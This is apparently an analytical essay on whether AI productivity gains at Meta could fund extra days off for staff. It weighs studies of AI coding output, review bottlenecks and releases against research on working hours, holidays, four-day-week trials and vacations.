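These figures probably overstate the increase in working time, as the researchers acknowledge. Every additional pull request leaves another timestamp, so someone who produces more will appear active on more days even without working more. A month also has about 21 weekdays, so the extra active day may have been a workday the developer previously spent in meetings. The increase in evening and weekend activity is harder to dismiss, but the company's target may have caused some of it.

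In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, regular Copilot users spent about 50 minutes less a week on email outside working hours, a fall of more than a third. They may have done other work in that time, but the result shows that AI does not have to extend the working day. The effect probably depends on both what the assistant does and what the employer asks for. People have less reason to log on after dinner if a tool has cleared their inbox than if an agent needs a new instruction every half hour.

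### Does this match what Bosworth wanted?

Bosworth hoped that staff would put their saved time into their work, and in the evidence so far, most people already do. Danish workers mostly moved on to other tasks, and employees at the company Ye studied took on more work without being told to. Hardly any study has found that AI shortened people's working hours. South Korea is the main exception, and even there workers mostly gained an easier day at work.

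These studies fit the rest of his answer less closely. Bosworth spoke of making more for users, but the hours in the studies also went into checking AI output, reading what colleagues' AI had written, and running experiments that had no result yet. He described his own extra hour as if he could choose how to use it, but many employees may find that new tasks fill the hour before they can decide. Determining whether the additional work reaches users would require data on finished products.

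None of this research covers Meta. The company's performance reviews and bonuses probably lead staff to spend saved time working, and the layoffs gave them another reason not to look idle. But if staff do spend the time that way, it would show how they respond to Meta's rules, and the employee was asking Meta to change one of those rules.

How people now use the time AI saves is also weak evidence of what they would prefer. AI tends to save time in small amounts. The average American user saves 2.2 hours a week, or about 26 minutes a day, and few employees can leave 26 minutes early every day without someone noticing. They can start another task or take a longer break, so surveys record those choices. Three extra days off a year would take the equivalent of about six minutes from each working day, but only an employer can combine those minutes into full days and close the office.

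Even if employees chose to spend every saved hour on more work, an employer would still have to consider their health and their families. Factory workers once commonly worked six days a week, but that was not a reason to refuse them Saturdays off.

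## Does more output reach users?

When an engineer saves an hour and writes more code, users benefit only if the code is released and they prefer the result. Suppose the engineer builds a new way to sort comments on Instagram. A colleague has to review the code, someone has to test it with the rest of the app, and a manager has to decide whether to release it. Users then have to notice the feature, try it and like it better than what they had.

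Many of these steps involve little coding. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes teams that produce far more code with AI but still have features "in progress" after six weeks. It attributes the delay to product decisions, design reviews, testing, legal compliance and release procedures, none of which gets faster when developers finish the first draft sooner.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

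*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which found more evening and weekend activity at one company, also examined what happened to the code. In June 2025, the company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests, those accepted into its main code, and let them use as much AI as they liked. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

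The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a general habit of splitting work into more pull requests.

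Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate was a 46% increase at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide rise that they could not attribute to individual developers' AI use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so if some started just as a busy project began, part of the measured gain would be due to the project.

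The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled for new features and grew by a factor of 2.6 for bug fixes. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or repaired new AI-written code.

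Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% before the change to 84% by the end, while the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total grew while that share fell, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The share on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%.

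Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reverts per developer rose by about 40%, and the number of faults affects users, not the share. Engineers may also repair a bad change without reverting it, or fail to notice it for months. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain.

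AI tools cost little compared with an engineer's salary. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. Reviewers' time was a bigger constraint. Even with automated reviews, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size.

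### From code to releases on GitHub

The company's records ended at the pull request. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It examines three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; agents that a developer supervises; and agents that complete a task alone.

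Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many people use AI without leaving a trace on GitHub. They matched on activity because people often try new tools when they are busy and their output would have been high anyway. As a check, they applied the method to two coding tools that do not use AI and found very small effects.

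The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what they would have produced without them. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for others to use.

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
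| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for releases covers only autocomplete and supervised agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the third kind of tool cannot publish a release by itself.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

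[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%, because people would still have to review and assemble the code.

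By the same formula, an engineer who spends Bosworth's extra hour reviewing or testing colleagues' work may do much more for users than one who spends it writing more code. Once the amount of code has doubled, writing another 10% increases the gain at the next stage from 21% to 22%, while spending 10% more human effort on that stage increases it to 32%. Demirer similarly suggested to Eastwood that companies move people and money to the end of the process, where teams release and maintain products.

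The two studies are compatible because they measured different stages. Pull requests rose by a factor of 2.1 per developer at the company and by an estimated 2.5 on GitHub, although the developers and methods differed. If the researchers at the company had also counted releases, they might have found a much smaller gain there too.

However, a count of releases can miss some of the benefit. A developer who puts twice as many improvements into each release gives users more without releasing more often. The estimate also leaves out anyone who published no releases in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool, so it misses people who published their first software because AI made it possible.

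### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues also examined new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores and more mildly on Google Play, but had changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

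The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The researchers cite a similar pattern in publishing. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of books released on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality declined.

Neither study measured how useful the software was. An app with 50 users may save each of them an hour a day, while most of the people who download a more popular app, even one with a million downloads, may lose interest within a week. The app-store data also exclude software that companies build for their own staff or sell to other businesses.

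Meta's position is different because its engineers mostly improve apps that people already have. It can also promote new apps to billions of people, and Zuckerberg plans to do this with the ones he credits to faster development. Meta told investors that Threads, its text-based social network, had passed 500 million monthly users by July 2026. Meta can therefore help people discover new apps better than almost any other developer can, but it cannot give them more time to try those apps.

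### Output per engineer at Meta

Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the company's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (28 January 2026) that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the beginning of 2025. She attributed most of the growth to coding agents and said the heaviest users of AI coding tools had increased their output by 80% in a year. Zuckerberg said on the same call that projects that had once needed a big team were starting to be completed by a single very talented person.

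Li did not define output, which could mean lines of code, pull requests, finished projects or an internal score combining them. She gave the figure per engineer, not per hour, so it could include longer working days. The 80% figure is even harder to interpret, because the heaviest users may have been engineers who were already speeding up or whose projects were well suited to AI.

The answer for Meta Days depends heavily on what Li was counting. On GitHub, supervised agents increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If gains at Meta shrank in the same proportions, a 30% gain in pull requests would become about 9% more releases, far more than the 1.3% needed to cover three days off. A 30% gain in lines of code would become only 0.8% more releases, too little to cover them. Both results are probably too low, since in Demirer and colleagues' model a small gain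 loses proportionally less than a large one, but a 30% gain could still leave either plenty of room for extra days off or very little.

Li expected the growth to accelerate over the following half-year. Neither Li nor Zuckerberg updated the 30% figure on July's investor call, weeks after Zuckerberg admitted to staff that progress on agents had been slow.

### Why Meta's user numbers cannot settle it

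Meta reports several measures of how much people use its apps. The changes below are from a year earlier.

| Quarter | Daily users of at least one app | Ads shown | Average price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | more than 3.5 billion | up 18% | up 6% |
| First, 2026 | 3.5 billion | up 19% | up 12% |
| Second, 2026 | 3.6 billion | up 14% | up 12% |

Meta also said that time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10% in the second quarter, and video time on Facebook by 9%. These are large increases for products this old, and Bosworth could fairly cite them as evidence that his staff were making things people use.

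They do not show that time saved by AI was responsible. Li credited most of the growth on Instagram to better recommendations. Some of those came from AI inside the product, which reads posts and predicts what each person will watch. Meta's executives often discuss this AI together with the AI that helps employees write code, but the two are separate. More computing power also helped. In late 2025 Meta doubled the number of chips it used to train its main ad-ranking model. This and a new model design increased clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5%.

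Advertising figures can also rise for other reasons. Meta's vice president of finance, Chad Heaton, said on the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that the increase in ads shown came mostly from more users and more use per person, and less from showing people more ads for the same amount of use. Li later attributed the higher price per ad partly to the economy and exchange rates.

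Meta also had more people to do the work. It ended 2025 with 6% more employees than a year before, many of them in AI, infrastructure and advertising. In January Li still expected the workforce to grow in 2026, and said Meta might want to hire more people if AI let each engineer achieve more. Meta reached the opposite conclusion when it laid people off four months later.

Events outside the company also affected Meta's usage figures. The Globe and Mail's *Meta (META) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records that daily users dipped slightly in the first quarter because of internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia. Without them, the number would have grown, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In July, the football World Cup final pushed WhatsApp traffic to a record 30 million messages a second.

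On the follow-up call, Li said Meta could measure the expected return from a single project reasonably well, but she was less certain about the total from many projects. For example, two changes to Instagram may each add a minute of use when engineers test them separately, but less than two minutes together because they compete for the same free time.

Meta could measure the combined effect by keeping a random group of users on an older version of an app for six months. Even that would not show how much of the effect came from time saved by AI.

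### How many new features can users absorb?

If people can absorb only a few new features a year, extra hours spent building more will soon stop helping. Each addition takes up screen space and some of the user's attention, as Bosworth argued in his 2023 essay. The app-store results fit this objection, since developers supplied more apps but total app use did not rise.

Some features also require effort from users before they are useful. Instagram now has a page called "Your Algo", where people can describe what they want to see, and Facebook has a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Meta said that more than 80% of the people who engaged with the Facebook tool kept using it, but did not say how many had tried it. A tool that a small group loves may still be worth building, though at Meta's scale it has much less effect than a change that reaches everyone.

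Bosworth's best reply is that much of an engineer's work adds nothing for users to learn. Better ranking improves what people see without adding a button. More than half of the posts that Instagram's main feed recommended in the second quarter were less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier, and users did not have to change a setting. Reliability work keeps WhatsApp running during a World Cup final, and safety work can prevent faults like the one that let strangers take over Instagram accounts. Engineers could spend many saved hours on such work before users had too much of it.

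This answers the objection about features, but it does not make every extra hour valuable, because ranking improvements can also run out. Li told investors in January that returns on Meta's projects might fall faster than the company expected. A count of releases or pull requests would not show that decline, because an engineer can keep producing changes that each achieve a little less than the last.

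AI may also save less time on this work than on new features. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Facebook dates from 2004 and Instagram from 2010, although Meta has rewritten much of both. If its engineers see the same pattern, AI will help them more with new products, which have to compete for users' attention, than with the older systems that billions of people already depend on.

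## Do shorter hours reduce output?

The calculations so far count a day off as a full day of lost output. If rest helps people get more done when they are at work, their employer loses less than that, and could lose nothing.

Meta's output would not fall if it gave staff three extra days off a year, or 1.3% of their working time, and they got about 1.3% more done in each remaining hour. Any gain from rest would be in addition to the time AI saves.

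A smaller gain would offset part of the lost output. Economists describe this with an elasticity, the percentage by which output changes when hours change by 1%. Three days off reduce output by the full 1.3% if the elasticity is 1, but by only about 0.65% if it is 0.5.

### Long weeks in munitions factories

Britain suspended its limits on factory hours when the First World War began, and many men in munitions plants worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In September 1915 the Ministry of Munitions appointed a committee to study fatigue and working hours. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed the committee's records, mostly from 1916. The records include 122 weekly averages for four groups of workers, whose weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Each group did one repetitive task, such as shaping parts for fuses, so the investigators could count its output.

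Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each additional hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A group working 70 hours produced about as much as one working 56. Workers who had no Sunday rest produced about 10% less than those who did, for the same weekly hours. Pencavel's estimates imply that 48 hours spread over six days yielded slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven.

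If engineers resembled these workers, how much Meta Days reduced output would depend on how long Meta's staff already work. Taking three more days off would reduce the output of someone with a 40-hour week by 1.3%, and that of someone who regularly works 60 hours by much less, because the last hours of such a long week add little. Bosworth's 120-hour weeks in Facebook's early years were nearly twice as long as the week in which shell workers produced most.

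The threshold could be different for programming than for shell-making, because a tired programmer can introduce a fault that colleagues spend days tracking down, while a tired machinist may spoil one part. The records leave out people who were too ill to work, so they may understate the harm from long hours. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, examined whether a long week leaves too little time to recover and so lowers output the week after. If it does, comparing hours and output within a single week misses some of the damage.

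Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann studied 332 agents at a more modern workplace, a Dutch call centre, in a paper published by the labour research institute IZA. According to a summary by the scheduling company Soon, *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* (2026), agents handled about 0.9% more calls on days when they worked 1% longer. Managers set the hours to match expected demand, so the result does not come from keen agents choosing long days. But the agents worked only 4.6 hours a day on average, and tiredness may matter more over a full day.

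### What a public holiday costs

The Meta employee asked for whole days off, which public holidays resemble more closely than shorter shifts do. Rosso and Wagner (2025), in *The Aggregate Effects of Public Holidays*, used data on holidays in more than 200 countries since 2000. When a holiday falls on a weekend and the government does not replace it, people work one more day than usual that year. The timing depends on the calendar, so the state of the economy cannot explain the difference in output. Rosso and Wagner estimate that the elasticity of output with respect to days worked is 0.17, with larger effects in manufacturing and no significant effect in agriculture. Euronews (2026), citing their earlier estimate of about 0.2, reports that one extra holiday reduces a country's annual output by 0.08%.

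In *Holy Days, Lost Days?*, Brüll (2025) applied a similar method to German manufacturing. German law restricts Sunday trading, so a holiday that falls on a Sunday closes few additional businesses. Holidays on weekdays reduced factory output modestly. Losing one workday would reduce annual output by 0.28% if the whole economy responded as factories do, or by 0.055% if only factories lost output. One day is about 0.4% of a working year, so the higher figure implies an elasticity of output to working days of roughly 0.7.

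The table applies these estimates to three extra days off at Meta.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Fall in output | Equivalent days of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions workers, below 49 hours a week | 1.0 | 1.3% | 3.0 |
| Dutch call centre | 0.9 | 1.2% | 2.7 |
| German holidays, higher estimate | 0.7 | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| Holidays in more than 200 countries | 0.17 | 0.2% | 0.5 |

The lowest figure is probably too low for Meta. National output can stay steady over a holiday even if nobody works better afterwards, because people buy the same groceries a day earlier and power stations keep running. Meta's apps would also keep showing ads while its engineers were at home, but the loss would come later, when improvements arrived late or never. Rosso and Wagner measured temporary changes in the calendar, and a firm can make up for one lost day more easily than for three lost days every year.

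### Trials of the four-day week

In July 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour* published results from the largest trial of shorter hours so far. Wen Fan, a sociologist at Boston College, led the trial with Schor and other colleagues. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, the trial followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. Each company spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings, and then cut hours without cutting pay.

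After six months, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better physical and mental health. The researchers compared them with staff at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. They attributed most of the improvement to better sleep, less fatigue and a greater ability to do the job, according to Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*. Wellbeing was still high a year after the trial began, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

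Better sleep could plausibly raise output per hour, but Fan and her colleagues did not analyse the companies' productivity. More than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week, which Fan takes as a sign that they were not worried about profits. All the results are self-reported by employees, and those who want to keep a day off have a reason to answer favourably. The companies also volunteered, and HealthDay reports that the researchers cautioned that such firms may have cared more about their employees' wellbeing from the start. The 12 comparison companies help rule out changes that affected all companies, but the companies were not randomly assigned to shorter hours.

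A British pilot with 61 organisations and about 2,900 workers collected some business figures from June to December 2022. Many of the participants probably appear in the larger trial too, since Boston College ran the staff surveys for both. *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reports that average hours fell from 38 to 34 a week. Some firms cut less than a full day, and some employees still worked on their day off. To keep output constant, the firms therefore needed about 12% more output per hour, roughly half the gain that a full four-day week requires.

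It is hard to tell whether they achieved it. The firms kept such different records that the researchers had no common measure of productivity, so they used revenue instead. At the 23 organisations with enough data, revenue rose by 1.4% during the trial. At another 24, revenue was 35% higher than in an earlier period, usually the second half of 2021. Neither figure isolates the effect of shorter hours. Prices in Britain rose by about 10% in 2022, many businesses were recovering from the pandemic, and a firm's revenue may depend on contracts it signed a year earlier.

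Managers rated the effect on productivity 7.5 out of 10 on average. Sick and personal days fell from 2.0 to 0.7 per employee per month, which would offset nearly a third of the time lost to a weekly day off. Resignations fell from 2 to 0.8 per 100 employees, saving some of the cost of finding and training replacements. But neither drop was statistically significant, so much of both may be due to chance.

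*Making It Stick* (Pignon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 54 of the 61 organisations still had the policy a year later, and 31 had made it permanent. Five had stopped and two did not reply. Staff in the follow-up survey worked 33 hours a week. They rated the intensity of their work, meaning high speed and tight deadlines, at 3.49 out of 5 before the pilot, 3.53 at its end and 3.39 a year later. On average, then, employees did not feel they had crammed five days' work into four, although staff at one small conservation charity did work harder from Monday to Thursday.

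Only one of the five organisations that gave up the policy took part in the follow-up research, compared with about half of those that continued, so researchers know far more about why it lasts than why it fails. That organisation, a small consultancy, had trouble meeting the expectations of clients who still worked five days and applying the policy fairly within its team. Its managers also seem to have lost interest, even though staff were happier and the firm had become more efficient. Of the 70 firms that signed up for the original pilot, nine did not start, some because they felt unprepared or could not measure performance in every department.

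Autonomy, the research organisation behind both British reports, helped to organise the pilot and advises firms on shortening their hours. Schor has campaigned for a shorter week. That is a reason to treat phrases like "resounding success" with some care, but not to doubt the hours or the number of firms that continued.

### Could firms just cut the meetings?

Firms in the trials reorganised their work and gave people time off at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. If cancelling pointless meetings raises output per hour by 12%, a firm that cancels them and keeps its 38-hour week can produce 12% more. On this view, the firms used a gain they could have had anyway to give people a day off.

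Supporters of shorter hours can reply that most firms have known about pointless meetings for years and still hold them. One person who skips a meeting may look uncooperative, but a whole team that wants to finish its week on Thursday has a reason to agree to hold fewer meetings. Fan and her colleagues argue similarly that a company-wide cut in hours prompts people to improve their working methods together. The trials cannot test this idea, because researchers would need some firms to reorganise without giving time off and others to give time off without reorganising.

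The argument is weaker for three days off a year. Losing a day every four months doesn't force a team to change its habits the way having to finish by Thursday every week does. Meta would therefore get little of this benefit from Meta Days, and would depend more on how the rest itself helps people.

AI could provide the productivity gain instead of cancelled meetings, but the British pilot ended weeks after ChatGPT's release, so its firms had to save time without today's tools. The example of the software start-up whose founder shortened the week because of AI is encouraging, but it had no comparison group. Trials of the kind OpenAI has proposed would be more informative.

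### How long the benefit of a vacation lasts

Research on vacations is a better guide to occasional days off, although it mostly covers longer breaks. Speth, Wendsche and Wegge combined 13 studies of 1,428 people in *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* (2023). Vacations lasted 11 days on average and improved wellbeing by 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. After the first week back at work, wellbeing no longer differed significantly from its level before the vacation. Longer vacations did not have larger effects, so the researchers recommended taking short ones regularly.

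Grant, Buchanan and Shockley reviewed 32 studies in *I need a vacation* (2025) and found a large effect that faded more slowly. Reynolds (2025), in *Holiday benefits last longer than we thought*, reports that wellbeing was still higher 21 days after people returned, and that the researchers estimated the benefit could last up to 43 days. Longer holidays improved wellbeing more, but the benefit faded faster. People who stopped thinking about work benefited most, which suggests that a day off spent answering messages helps much less.

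The timing of the first survey may explain some of the disagreement. People are often rushing to finish work and pack in the last days before a trip, so a survey taken then makes the vacation look more helpful than it was. *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination* (Thomsen, Syrek and colleagues, 2026) recommends a baseline two weeks earlier and notes that the three main reviews of the subject included only one randomised trial.

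In that trial, Blank and colleagues studied 40 middle managers who took four nights off. *Short Vacation Improves Stress-Level and Well-Being in German-Speaking Middle-Managers* reports lower strain and better wellbeing even 45 days later. The managers were randomly assigned to stay in a hotel or at home, but both groups had a vacation, so the experiment did not compare time off with work. *Effects of short vacations, vacation activities and experiences on employee health* (2012) followed 80 workers through breaks of four or five days. Their health and wellbeing improved by 0.62 standard deviations, but the effect faded after they got home.

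Even a lasting improvement in wellbeing might do little for output. Suppose one day off raises a person's output by a fixed percentage until the effect ends. To win back the lost day, output would have to rise by:

- 20% if the effect lasts one working week
- 6.7% if it lasts three weeks
- about 3.2% if it lasts 43 days, or roughly 31 working days

A 20% improvement after a single day off is implausible, especially for people who already have four weeks of vacation. A 1% improvement that lasts three weeks is easier to believe and would make up 15% of the work lost to the day off. Spreading three days across the year should help, because the benefit of each could fade before the next begins. In 2020, Facebook instead put all three in one week.

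Direct evidence on performance is thin. Fritz and Sonnentag (2006), in *Recovery, well-being, and performance-related outcomes*, asked 221 university employees about their performance and effort before and after a vacation, but people are poor judges of their own output, as surveys of AI users have also found. A study with a more objective measure suggests that time off may hurt performance. The Psychologist describes research by Jason Hockenberry and Lorens Helmchen, who found that slightly more patients died when their surgeon had not operated the day before. Surgeons may lose a little sharpness while away, or may schedule their sickest patients for their first day back. Programmers also need time after a break to remember where they left off.

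### Total output in a race

Bosworth could accept that rest makes people more productive and still refuse the days off. If three more days off raised output per hour by 0.5%, Meta's total output would fall by 0.8% because staff would work fewer hours. A company racing its competitors to release a product cares about total output and the release date, since users do not choose an app for its engineers' hourly output.

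Time off may also reduce output more when AI writes much of the code. Demirer and colleagues found that people still have to review, test and release what the tools produce. If everyone at Meta takes a Friday off, agents can keep writing code, but the queue for human review grows. Meta would lose the hours of work that AI replaces least well. On the other hand, reviewers have to notice mistakes, and tired people are likely to miss more of them.

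The munitions committee faced this problem when Britain needed as many shells as possible, however many hours they took to make. Most of the workers earned more when they made more. The committee still recommended shorter weeks in January 1916, because it expected total output to stay the same, and in 1918 it recommended cutting them further. So longer hours are not always better in a race, and a manager who wants the most output has a reason to stop people from working 70-hour weeks.

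At 40 hours, though, the same records support Bosworth, since output there fell in proportion to hours. Unless Meta's engineers work far longer than a standard week, a few days off would probably reduce the company's output, by at most about 1.3%. A company can reasonably decide that this loss is too large during a race, or that it is worth accepting to keep experienced people.

### From small firms to Meta

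Two-thirds of the firms in the British pilot had 25 employees or fewer, and the largest had about 1,000. Meta had more than 75,000 at the end of June. The owner of a 20-person agency can ask everyone which day they want off, see within a week whether work is falling behind and change the plan. At Meta, a team in California may depend on colleagues in London who have a different day off, and thousands of managers would interpret the rules differently.

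A care company with several hundred staff, one of the larger participants, had some of these problems. It called the day off "a privilege, not a right" and let people take it once they had finished their work. Office teams took it every week, but staff at sites that needed a minimum number of people often could not, which caused resentment. Meta would have a similar divide between engineers who can pause their work and those who must keep its apps running.

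Size also has advantages. A large company probably has more meetings to cut, and its bigger teams can cover for someone who is away. Three days a year is also a far smaller change than the British firms made. Their employees worked about four hours less each week, or roughly 25 days less a year. If those firms did maintain their output, Meta should be able to manage three days, although it would lack the weekly pressure that made small firms reorganise.

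In 1893 William Mather cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 and judged the result a success. Some government workshops followed him, but most private employers doubted his results, and 48 hours did not become the norm in British industry for another 25 years. Their doubts had some basis, since a firm that volunteers for shorter hours may be unusually well suited to them.

Meta could test this by giving the days to some teams at random, but it would need a very large sample. If output per person typically varies by half of its average, a standard calculation gives about 23,000 people in each group to detect a 1.3% difference reliably, or fewer if the company also knows how much each person produced before. Meta is one of the few companies large enough to run that experiment, but it would first need a measure of output that its engineers could not raise just by submitting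 more code.
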